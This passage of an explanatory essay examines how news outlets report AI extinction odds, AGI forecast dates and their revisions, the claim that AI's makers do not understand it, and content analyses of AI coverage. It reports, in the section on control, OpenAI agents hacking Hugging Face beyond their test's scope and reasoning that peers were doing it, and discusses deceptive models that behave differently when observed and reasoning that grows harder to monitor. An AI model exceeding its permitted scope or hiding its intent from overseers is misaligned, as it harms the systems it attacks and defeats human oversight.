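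Axios handled the list more carefully than TechRadar. It said there is "no scientific way" to determine the odds and that some people mean extinction by "doom" while others include the collapse of civilisation or loss of control. But it gave the numbers without saying which meaning each person used, so readers could not apply the warning. For further estimates, it linked to a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. Such a list can be accurate, but a campaign group has reasons to collect some estimates more eagerly than others.

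*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* argues that even a 5% chance of killing everyone would be cause for extreme alarm, so readers should take such lists of estimates as experts across the field "reporting that we're facing a genuine emergency". It does not claim that the numbers are close to reality. This reading works whether 10% or 20% is right, but it depends on who is on the list, and LeCun reports no emergency. A survey, despite its faults, would better show how widely researchers share the alarm.

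Other explainers mentioned no percentage in their headlines. Scripps News published T.M. Brown's *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (2026), whose summary attributed the warning to "people in the artificial intelligence industry" and gave a deadline but no odds. The phrase "some researchers" is hard to dispute, but it could mean a few people or half the field. The public radio programme On the Media focused on the "feverish debate" itself in *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*.

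In its headline, CNBC gave Hubinger's number as "more than 10%" and said that experts would "weigh in" on it. Live Terminal, a market news site, reposted the story and suggested watching trading volumes when the stock market opened.

### Marketing and distraction

Hubinger posted when Anthropic was weeks away from its initial public offering. Axios reported that many people saw his post as either a terrible communications blunder or "fear marketing". On the second view, the post would appeal to investors because a product capable of ending the world must be extremely powerful.

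Coxon had anticipated this charge and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. This is a good answer for Coxon, at least regarding Anthropic, but it doesn't apply to Hubinger, who had supplied the number and still worked there.

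In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026), the technology writer Karl Bode argued that the industry had convinced the press to spread doomsday stories that exaggerate what its software can do, help bring about laws that protect big companies, and distance executives from their own bad choices. He thought journalists went along because such stories attract clicks without challenging anyone rich. He also pointed out that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months and had offered no evidence.

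Bode is right that the coverage contained little evidence for the number. But he describes the warning as a claim that software has become sentient and is thinking about killing everyone. Neither Coxon nor Hubinger said that in the posts that outlets quoted, and Hubinger said the opposite about present models. The warning was about future systems, so showing that today's systems don't fit it is a poor rebuttal.

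The science writer Philip Ball made a better case in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He was dismayed that journalists had asked so little about where the claims came from, and thought they had assumed that people who build a technology must know best what it will do. When Hinton endorsed Hubinger's estimate on Newsnight, the presenter answered only "Wow. Oh my god." Ball blamed technology companies' long effort to present themselves as geniuses whose work outsiders can't understand, and thought the companies now seemed to believe this themselves.

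If they do believe it, they are not lying to raise a share price, so Ball's complaint is different from the charge of fear marketing. A sincere warning can still serve a company's interests, and reporters should question it either way. They could most usefully have asked Hubinger how he got to 10%.

The usual reply to the marketing charge is that these views long predate the share sale. Axios published Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% in February 2024, and Christiano gave his estimates in 2023, when he was running a nonprofit. Ball himself traces the warnings to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom was selling AI. This history makes it hard to argue that the industry invented the story, though Ball's subtitle suggests it did by calling the story "imposed by the AI industry itself".

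It doesn't rule out a commercial motive. Anthropic was already raising money in 2024, when Axios put the total raised at $7.3 billion, and a company could publicise an old and sincere belief at a convenient moment. Hubinger's own words are better evidence against a planned campaign, because a company about to sell shares would be unlikely to advertise that it has no plan for controlling the product it is racing to build. Coxon's suggestion that the world may need a temporary ban on improving AI models would also be unlikely to attract investors.

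The charge of distraction doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Bode thinks that talk of extinction draws attention away from pollution, harm to workers and the use of AI to automate systems that already treat people badly. The Fox Business story mentions none of these, though a short report on a resignation over extinction risk would be unlikely to. Maxwell's article does cover some past incidents, reporting that OpenAI disclosed in July that one of its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and that Anthropic and Meta later acknowledged hacks by their own systems. But the article includes those incidents because they support the extinction story's warning about losing control.

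However, Axios noted that Americans had been turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream topic, so the public had evidently heard about some present harms. A single burst of coverage is not enough to tell whether people then paid less attention to those harms, though researchers have tested the effect of such stories in an experiment.

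## Forecast dates for AGI and their revision in the news

Some of the September 2026 headlines gave a year without odds, as coverage of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive work) often does. Careful forecasters spread their probability of AGI arriving over many years, but a headline usually gives only one of those years.

### Mode and median

The mode of such a forecast is the most likely year. The median is the date by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance that AGI has arrived. Other percentiles work the same way: the 25th percentile is the date by which that chance reaches 25%. The mode usually comes before the median, because AGI can't arrive earlier than now but could take many decades. The table shows an invented forecast made in January 2026.

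| Period | Chance that AGI arrives then | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 13% | 18% |
| 2028 | 11% | 29% |
| 2029 | 9% | 38% |
| 2030 | 8% | 46% |
| 2031 | 7% | 53% |
| 2032 | 6% | 59% |
| 2033 to 2038 | 16% | 75% |
| Later or never | 25% | |

In one forecaster's probability distribution for the arrival of AGI, the most likely year is 2027 and the median falls in 2031. The 25th percentile falls in 2028, and the 75th is the end of 2038. A reporter who asked for the most likely year could write "Expert predicts AGI in 2027", even though the forecaster puts the odds against AGI by the end of that year at more than four to one. A reporter who asked for the median could write "Expert expects AGI by 2031", or even "AGI probably more than five years away". If one newspaper prints the most likely year this year and another prints the median next year,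 readers will think that AGI has been delayed by four years, although the forecaster has not changed their mind.

Median dates also move later as time passes without AGI. Suppose two years pass this way and the forecaster learns nothing else. The forecaster drops the 18% assigned to 2026 and 2027 and scales the remaining 82% up to 100%. Half of 82 is 41, the total originally assigned to 2028 through 2032, so the new median is the end of 2032, more than a year later than the old one.

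### The AI 2027 scenario

The best-known forecast date comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which a fictional company automates its own coding and research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario. It has a "race" ending, in which AI kills all humans in 2030, and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending. The group drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It wrote that its goal was "predictive accuracy", but also that it was depicting one of many possible futures.

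*Introducing AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten at the launch, answered "Sort of no" to whether the team really expected events to move as fast as in its scenario, because Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project. The median of a co-author, Eli Lifland, was 2031. The year in the title was the mode, the single most likely year. A group that names a forecast after its mode should expect readers to take it for a prediction, but this group did not add a note explaining the difference until November 2025.

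The way the scenario was written may also favour early dates. Its writers finished one period before starting the next, and a writer who always picks the most likely next event leaves out delays that are individually unlikely. If a story has ten steps and each has an independent 10% chance of a serious delay, the chance of at least one such delay is about 65%.

### The "delay" of January 2026

At the end of December 2025 the group published a new forecasting model, and newspapers soon reported that its forecast dates had moved back. The Guardian's story, republished as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, opened by reporting that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". It put autonomous coding in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence in 2034. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*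 reported a revised "doom timeline" with the same 2034 date.

In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland replied for the group that the newspapers had compared its old mode with new figures based on medians. They had also mistaken the model's default settings, which used Lifland's assumptions, for Kokotajlo's opinion. Lifland conceded that the group had not made its old medians or its new mode very prominent.

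The reply also accused the Guardian of implying that the authors had been confident about 2027. That is a little unfair, since the story said that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had longer timelines. But a reader who saw 2027 in the scenario's title and 2034 in the newspaper would have counted a delay of seven years, when the medians for AGI had moved much less.

| When they gave it | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
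|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. Both men had become less worried about the next few years, so newspapers were right to report a change.

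Other outlets strayed further from the scenario. In Inc, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) opened by claiming that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027, more than three years before humanity dies out in the scenario. The Daily Mirror's headline promised to reveal "exactly how long is left", though the new forecast gave no date for the end of humanity. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described 2027 as only a "central estimate", but the central estimate is the median, which was later than 2027.

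### Back to 2027

Three months later the dates began to move earlier instead of later. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August the dates moved slightly earlier again.

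The group's latest forecast is from 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" some time in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development substantially. With such a system, a company would prefer an all-AI research staff to the best human team without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance that the superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

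Their main reason was a report by METR, which had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's internal models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, though other assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the original scenario. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4%.

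A revision this large, based mostly on one report, attracted criticism. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that METR's evidence was about automating AI research and didn't show that the resulting systems would soon surpass experts in every other field. People with long timelines mostly doubt that later step. Tadepalli also distrusted informal polls in which Anthropic staff reported working up to 12 times faster. He calculated that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such trade-offs, their answers implied a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction of the revision but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

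The headline of *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), a story for the defence news site Defense One, continues "Experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year". The phrase "may arrive as soon as" refers to the early end of a forecast and fits almost any probability. It would be accurate for someone who gave 2027 a 60% chance and for the invented forecaster, who gave it only 13%.

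### Surveys and forecasting platforms

The forecast from AI Impacts' surveys of researchers moved even more, by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Grace and colleagues combined respondents' answers into one forecast for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans. The forecast gave a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in 2022 and by 2047 in 2023. The 2023 forecast also gave a 10% chance by 2027, so the year in *AI 2027* was already within the range researchers took seriously.

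The wording of the question made a bigger difference to the forecast than the 13-year change between surveys. Respondents asked to name the year in which the chance of machines doing every task would reach 50% gave a combined answer 17 years away, while those asked for the chance by fixed years put the 50% date 34 years away. The change between surveys was still real, because even 34 years is shorter than the 37 years of the combined 2022 forecast. Respondents asked when machines could do every occupation, instead of every task, gave a 50% date of 2116. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of about 70 years between the answers to two such similar questions.

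Forecast dates on Metaculus, a site where anyone can submit forecasts, have moved both earlier and later. In a copy that Longterm Wiki saved in February 2026, the forecast for the first general AI system was April 2033. By July 2026 it was November 2030. A separate question asks about "weakly general" AI, a single system that must, among other things, solve the maths part of a US college entrance exam from pictures and explore every room of an old video game. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported in 2023 that the expected date had fallen from 2050 to January 2026 in about three years. That month passed, and by July the forecast was September 2027.

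FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked researchers who had published at least two dated forecasts. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025, several then moved them later, and everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved them earlier again. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found that five kinds of expert had all shortened their estimates, but concluded that none of the forecasts was especially reliable.

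### What executives promised

By early 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, a deadline that has not yet passed. Shorter-term predictions are easier to check. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks three of them as missed: Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code that year, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce.

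Altman later spoke more cautiously, describing an automated AI researcher by March 2028 as an "internal goal" in October 2025 and adding, "We may totally fail at this goal." Because he called it a goal, missing it would not mean that anyone had made a false prediction. Anthropic, Amodei's company, forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027, while FutureSearch's chart shows Amodei's own date moving later during 2025. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for predicting anything, but has to work out what would count as success and says it would have been better if the company had made intermediate predictions too.

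Executives do much better in Todd's scoring, where what they expected in six months took six to 18. The two results are compatible, because a prediction that comes true a year late is a miss in a ledger that records only hits and misses, but roughly right to someone measuring the delay. The ledger also collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, and only five had been settled by September 2026, so its success rate of one in five is weak evidence about executives in general.

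### Which AGI?

Whether a forecast was met or missed depends on how its terms are defined. The 90% in Amodei's forecast, for example, could refer to code at AI companies or to all code worldwide. The table lists forecasts that a headline could describe as dates for AGI or human-level AI.

| Forecast | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can replace all of a company's AI researchers | probably 2027 |
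| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI | November 2030 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AI that beats most professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 2116 |

The 2050 date comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The 25th percentile was 2039 and the 75th was 2065. These dates assume that AGI comes before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. For an overall chance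 of 50%, the conditional chance has to reach 62.5% (0.50 ÷ 0.80), which would happen in the late 2050s. A reporter who writes "experts expect AGI by 2050" therefore omits the condition and gives a date several years too early.

Some forecasts don't define AGI. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in the *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will grade this in a year's time. Benaich grades old predictions, and counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. By the end of 2027, some people will probably think existing systems qualify as AGI and others won't, so Benaich and any critics could both claim to have been right.

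### Updating, or moving the prophecy?

The "delay" in Kokotajlo's forecast appeared in the news a year before 2027 began, when no deadline had passed, and within three months the dates were moving earlier. This timing doesn't fit the comparison a suspicious reader might make with a preacher who sets a new date each time the world fails to end. The group had also published its probabilities beforehand and given reasons for each change. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with events and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75%. This slower pace is a good reason to expect AGI somewhat later than in the scenario.

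Some of the group's choices make it harder to tell when its forecasts have failed. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they announced that their forecasts would from then on assume development as fast as is technically feasible. They think this is more informative than guessing how governments will act, and it probably is. But if 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, they could blame a slowdown. They also dropped some old predictions from their grading. After their prediction about public interest in AI turned out to be their biggest error, they wondered whether they should have measured that interest differently. They disclosed all this themselves.

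A more plausible criticism is that forecasters react too slowly. As FutureSearch puts it, "Good Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict which direction they will update." If you expect to be more worried next month, you should be more worried now. Strictly, the rule applies to probabilities rather than medians, which tend to move later as time passes without AGI. Yet Kokotajlo's recorded medians only moved earlier, from about 2070 in 2018 to 2050, 2030, 2029 and then 2027 by the end of 2022. Mowshowitz thought many of the November revisions made up for earlier failures to update. The forecasters also influence one another. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, the group gave some weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting that research would soon be automated. Many revisions in the same month may therefore double-count the same evidence.

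Better records would help separate these explanations. Each forecast needs a date, a definition, its conditions and several percentiles, and old versions have to stay public. Someone other than the forecaster should judge the result. Asking about events due within a year also helps. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined forecasts of this kind and found that the median forecast was mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. Half of those forecasters expected human-level AI by 2030, so their near-term accuracy is a small reason to take that date seriously.

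Percentiles determine how much a failed date should count against a forecaster. Suppose the invented forecaster gave an 82% chance that 2027 would end without AGI, a more confident one gave 5%, and a sceptic gave 99%. If 2027 does end without AGI, the outcome favours the invented forecaster over the more confident one by about 16 to 1, and the sceptic over the invented forecaster by only 1.2 to 1. If newspapers record only that the first two "predicted AGI in 2027", both will appear equally wrong.

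## "Even its creators don't understand it"

Besides giving odds and dates, journalists convey what experts don't know about AI by saying that even the people who build it don't understand it. In Gustafson and Rice's scheme, this is deficient uncertainty, a known gap in knowledge. Unlike a p(doom), the claim is about systems that already exist, so researchers can check how much of it is true.

### From "black box" to "unknown waters"

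In April 2023 the CBS programme 60 Minutes interviewed Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. According to the transcript, CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, Pichai said that everyone in the field calls an aspect of AI a "black box", because they can't quite tell why a model gave an answer or got it wrong. He added that they had some ideas and that their understanding was improving. The interviewer, Scott Pelley, asked why Google had "turned it loose on society" anyway, and Pichai replied that nobody fully understands the human mind either. Fox News' *Google CEO admits people ‘don’t fully understand’ how artificial intelligence works* presented his remarks as a confession, although AI researchers commonly said the same.

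In the programme's most striking example, CBS told viewers that a Google system had adapted on its own to Bengali, a language "it was not trained to know". AIwire (2023) reported that Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face thought the system had most likely seen Bengali in training and that Google was choosing not to learn what its training data contained. If she was right, Google could have explained the result by checking that data.

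Axios' *AI's scariest mystery* (2023) attributed much of the difficulty of understanding AI to randomness, because a chatbot can answer the same question in different ways. The randomness comes in when the program picks the next word from a ranked list, and developers can reduce it with a setting called temperature. The article's explanation is misleading because a model that always picks the top word is just as hard to understand.

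Magazine explainers were often more careful. Scientific American called the inventors of these systems "baffled" by some of their abilities, but added that at one level researchers understand language models "perfectly well". The word "exactly" makes the claim in the title of MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) much easier to defend.

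The most quoted version came from Dario Amodei, who wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" and that people outside the field were right to be concerned. In June, Axios quoted this in a column that called the companies' ignorance the "wildest, scariest, indisputable truth" about language models. The column also quoted ChatGPT on how opaque such models are, after a person at OpenAI confirmed the answer was accurate.

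Sam Altman's "unknown waters" remark to Axios (2026) in early September was about where the technology is going, not how a model computes its answers. He concluded that "caution, care is extremely warranted", but also said that things had "gone quite well so far". Six days later, Axios reused the "unknown waters" line in its explainer on how AI could kill everyone, without the call for caution or the optimism.

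### What developers can and cannot explain

Developers choose a model's basic design, the kind of data it learns from and the training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers called weights until the model predicts text well. They can read every weight and could, in principle, do the arithmetic for an answer by hand. But they still wouldn't know why the model chose one word over another when summarising a financial document, to use Amodei's example. Axios compared saying that a model is all maths to saying that the human body is all atoms, which is true but seldom helpful.

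Researchers also lack a full theory of why training works. MIT Technology Review reported that Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards at OpenAI tried to teach models to add. The models memorised the sums they were shown but failed on new ones. Then the researchers accidentally left some experiments running for days instead of hours, and the models learned to add numbers they hadn't seen. Researchers named this sudden success grokking but still disagreed about its cause. So "nobody knows how it works" may mean that nobody can explain what a trained model does, or why training produced it.

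Interpretability researchers try to explain what a trained model does. The first obstacle is that most neurons, the network's basic units, respond to several unrelated concepts. Amodei describes how Anthropic and others used a technique called a sparse autoencoder to find combinations of neurons, called features, that each match a clearer concept. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations, which is good evidence that the feature influences what the model writes.

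Researchers then traced how features affect one another. When the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates a "Dallas" feature, which triggers a "Texas" feature. "Texas" and "capital" together then trigger "Austin". The model reaches the answer through an intermediate step that a person would recognise and that researchers can locate.

This is a real explanation, but it covers only one easy question. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million is at most 3% of them. Researchers call these chains of features circuits, and had traced only a few of what he expects to be millions. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), a model may also use different procedures for slightly different versions of the same task, and may contain many separate groups of components that do exactly the same thing. Researchers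 therefore can't conclude that a group does nothing just because switching it off changes nothing.

A later review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), lists similar limits. An explanation may cover only one of several mechanisms behind a behaviour, the work scales poorly to large models, and a change that steers one model may fail on another. The review describes these as "open challenges but not fundamental barriers". Researchers know the training procedure completely and some of the mechanisms in part, so "Nobody knows how it works" is too strong. It would be accurate to say that nobody can fully explain most of what a large model does.

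### Explaining, predicting and controlling

In September 2026 Axios wrote that the people building AI admit they can't fully control it "because they don't fully understand it". This treats explaining how AI works and controlling it as almost the same thing, and leaves out predicting its behaviour, though each of the three is possible without the others.

Amodei says people understand some systems, such as cellular automata, in principle but not in detail. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule. Anyone can learn the rule in a minute, but often the only way to find out how the grid will look after a thousand steps is to run them all. Conversely, a company can predict from tests that a chatbot will get most sums right without knowing how it does them. Prediction is hardest for models that don't exist yet. Lauro Langosco, a researcher at Cambridge, told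 MIT Technology Review that nobody would know what GPT-5 could do until OpenAI had trained and tested it.

Developers can fail to control an AI system even when they can later explain its behavior. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators read one agent's written reasoning, which gave OpenAI a plausible explanation for the attack. According to Axios, the agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

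A model's written reasoning may not match what it computes, and future models may produce less of it. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expected models' reasoning to become even harder to monitor.

Interpretability could help with control by giving researchers another way to find faults. In an experiment that Amodei describes, one team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools, but they knew there was a flaw to find. Anthropic wants such tools to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. In September 2026, a week before his 10% estimate made headlines, Evan Hubinger wrote that checking models for alignment was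 "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, perhaps from interpretability.

### A reason for alarm or for dismissal

People use the phrase to support two opposite conclusions. One is that a technology nobody understands may well turn on us, which is roughly how Axios used it in 2025. The other is that nobody can speak confidently about AI without understanding it, so readers can ignore the warnings. This second argument would also apply to reassurances. In the 60 Minutes broadcast, Google's James Manyika said of the company's chatbot, "There's nobody there." A viewer could cite Pichai's "black box" remark against that statement as easily as against a prediction of doom.

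Neither conclusion follows just from not knowing how something works. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, though researchers still don't know exactly how it steadies people's moods. Trials have shown that it helps prevent relapses, and doctors know that slightly too much is poisonous, so they test patients' blood. The unknown mechanism is no reason to ban lithium or to treat the danger of an overdose as mere opinion. The example also casts doubt on Amodei's claim that the lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

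Not knowing how an AI system works is a reason for alarm only if you also believe that the system could do great harm, that there is some reason to expect it to, and that tests wouldn't catch the problem in time. Dismissing the concern because of that ignorance assumes that only knowledge of a mechanism can justify confidence. That assumption is false, since doctors are confident that lithium treats bipolar disorder without fully knowing how it works.

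Axios reported that AI companies defend themselves by arguing that people needn't fully understand a technology to tame or trust it. That is true if the testing is good enough, but testing easily misses rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations would miss it about 90% of the time. Across a million users having one conversation each, it would happen about 100 times.

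Drug trials also miss rare side effects, but lithium can't act differently when it is being observed. A deceptive AI might, which is why Amodei says that trying to detect deception by talking to a model is like asking people whether they are terrorists. A new model may also differ from the one that passed the tests, and nobody can test a superintelligence that doesn't exist. The comparison with lithium therefore supports confidence in the tested behaviour of today's systems, but much less confidence in the future systems that worry people most.

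Amodei also points out that opacity hides evidence of danger. If researchers can't look inside a model for a plan to deceive them, they have to rely on theoretical arguments, which some people find compelling and others find laughable. He sympathises with both reactions. The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick takes a similar position on whether AI is intelligent. In *What Is Claude?*, a New Yorker article, Lewis-Kraus writes that she divides people into "fanboys", who think language models are intelligent and perhaps conscious, and "curmudgeons", who think there is nothing there. She suggests that it is also all right "to not know". Pavlick works on interpretability, and she treats not knowing as a reason to run experiments.

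### Mystery and responsibility

Some critics think the phrase does harm even when it is true. *Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020) uses its title to describe talk that presents deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, as magical and beyond current science, yet able to detect deep truths about people with great accuracy. Companies can cite the accuracy as a reason to use these systems, and when something goes wrong, they can say the systems are too mysterious for anyone to have foreseen it.

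One of Campolo and Crawford's cases is a 2018 study that used a neural network to guess people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. It was right for 81% of the men and 71% of the women, compared with 61% and 54% for human judges. The researchers couldn't fully explain the result, but concluded that faces contain more information about sexuality than the human brain can perceive. Campolo and Crawford object that the impressive percentages drew attention away from the lack of a causal explanation and from whether anyone should build such a system.

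Another case is AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. A Wired reporter called one of its moves beautiful and wrote of machines having "moments of genius". Campolo and Crawford reply that the program was doing mathematical optimisation on a scale far beyond human play. Their description removes the magic, but it applies to every move the program made, including the bad ones, so it doesn't explain why the program chose the move the reporter admired.

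Campolo and Crawford accept that experts lack a theory of why deep learning works so well, and many researchers insist on this point. Mikhail Belkin, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told MIT Technology Review that "we're not completely ignorant" but that theory was very far from explaining what the models can do. He had thought his own theory covered the basics until people built models that could speak 100 languages. Belkin also helped discover a puzzling pattern in which some models' errors fall, rise, and then fall again as the models grow. According to textbook statistics, the errors should keep rising.

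Some researchers find this less mysterious. Alicia Curth, a statistician at Cambridge, argued that the puzzle disappears if one measures a model's complexity differently, and that existing mathematics is enough to explain it. Arvind Narayanan objected more broadly in a 2023 tweet quoted by Axios, calling the "blackboxness" of neural networks "vastly exaggerated" and saying that researchers had excellent tools for analyzing them. He thought progress was held back because people in the field admired building more than understanding, and because companies got more funding than research on AI's effects on society. If he is right, the ignorance is real but partly a choice, and a company can be responsible for it.

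Admitting ignorance can also make it harder to avoid blame. Pelley, for example, asked Pichai why Google had released something it didn't fully understand. A company whose chief executive has warned the public can hardly say later that nobody could have known. Still, critics have some reason to be suspicious. Amodei calls it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how very powerful AI works, but argues that interpretability is too immature for governments to require it. He asks them to make companies disclose their safety practices instead.

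### The "alien" in the headlines

In *An Alien in the Newsroom*, Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) tried to measure a related kind of mystification. They define "AI anxiety" as the unease that news creates by portraying AI as an alien that is autonomous, opaque and independent of humans. They cite the historian Yuval Noah Harari's statement that humanity has "just encountered an alien intelligence", and object that people built AI rather than encountering it and that the word "encountered" understates its makers' responsibility.

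The researchers collected 1,682 headlines about AI from ten newspapers in the United States, Britain, Spain, France and Germany, covering the six months before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. They used software and manual coding to identify features such as AI as the subject of the sentence, verbs that normally describe human actions, words about the future or uncertainty, and mentions of AI replacing people or escaping control. They then used a statistical method to combine nine such features into a score from 0 to 10.

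After the launch, the number of headlines rose from 273 to 1,409 and the average score rose by about 11%. The score fell by 7% in the national newspapers but rose by 61% in the regional ones. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that newsrooms with little experience of AI were less prepared for the sudden demand.

The 61% increase for the regional papers calls for some caution. Four of the five had increases of between 16% and 59%, and the fifth published very few headlines. The group figure may be higher because the mix of papers changed. The study's growth figures imply that La Voz de Galicia, which had the lowest score of all ten papers, published roughly three-quarters of the regional headlines before ChatGPT and about a third afterwards. The nine features are also only weakly consistent with one another, with a reliability coefficient of 0.587, below the 0.7 that researchers usually look for.

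Opacity is part of the definition of AI anxiety, but the score doesn't measure it directly. A headline saying that researchers may be unable to explain a chatbot's answers would probably gain points for its uncertain wording, even though the statement is accurate. The study also didn't survey readers, so it can't show whether these headlines made anyone anxious.

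## What content analyses of AI news have measured

The AI-anxiety score came from a content analysis, in which researchers systematically code a sample of texts to measure how often defined features occur. Researchers need a systematic sample to learn how often headlines change a number, or how much AI news is about catastrophe.

### How coding works

Researchers choose which texts to sample, then write a codebook that defines each feature to look for. At least two people apply it independently to the same texts. If they often disagree, the definitions are probably too vague.

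Raw agreement between coders can mislead because some of it happens by chance. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024), two coders sorted sentences about AI and danger into those that present AI as a danger, those that present it as a protection, and the rest. They agreed on 78.5% of 200 sentences from before ChatGPT's launch and 81.5% of 200 from after it. But Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, fell from 0.675 to 0.637. Most of the later sentences presented AI as a danger, so coders sorting at random in the same proportions would have agreed on 49% of them, compared with 34% of the earlier ones. Kappa for the later set is therefore (0.815 − 0.49) ÷ (1 − 0.49), or about 0.64. Krippendorff's alpha, another common measure, also corrects for chance agreement, and researchers usually want it to reach 0.80.

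Few teams can read tens of thousands of articles, so some now have language models code them and compare the results with human coding. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, had GPT-4o write a one-sentence summary of every harm in each article. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these summaries into about 30 categories, with intercoder agreement (alpha) of 0.97, and GPT-4o then sorted the same summaries. The researchers classed 38 summaries as existential risk. GPT-4o did the same for 36 of them, a recall of 95%, but it also included 12 others, which lowered its precision to 75%. Errors like these will inflate estimates of how often the news mentions existential risk.

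The GPT-4o instructions printed in the paper's appendix also give the wrong definition for existential threats, repeating one about unequal access to AI. If GPT-4o received this version, it must have relied on the category's name, which evidently worked well enough.

### Existential risk as a share of coverage

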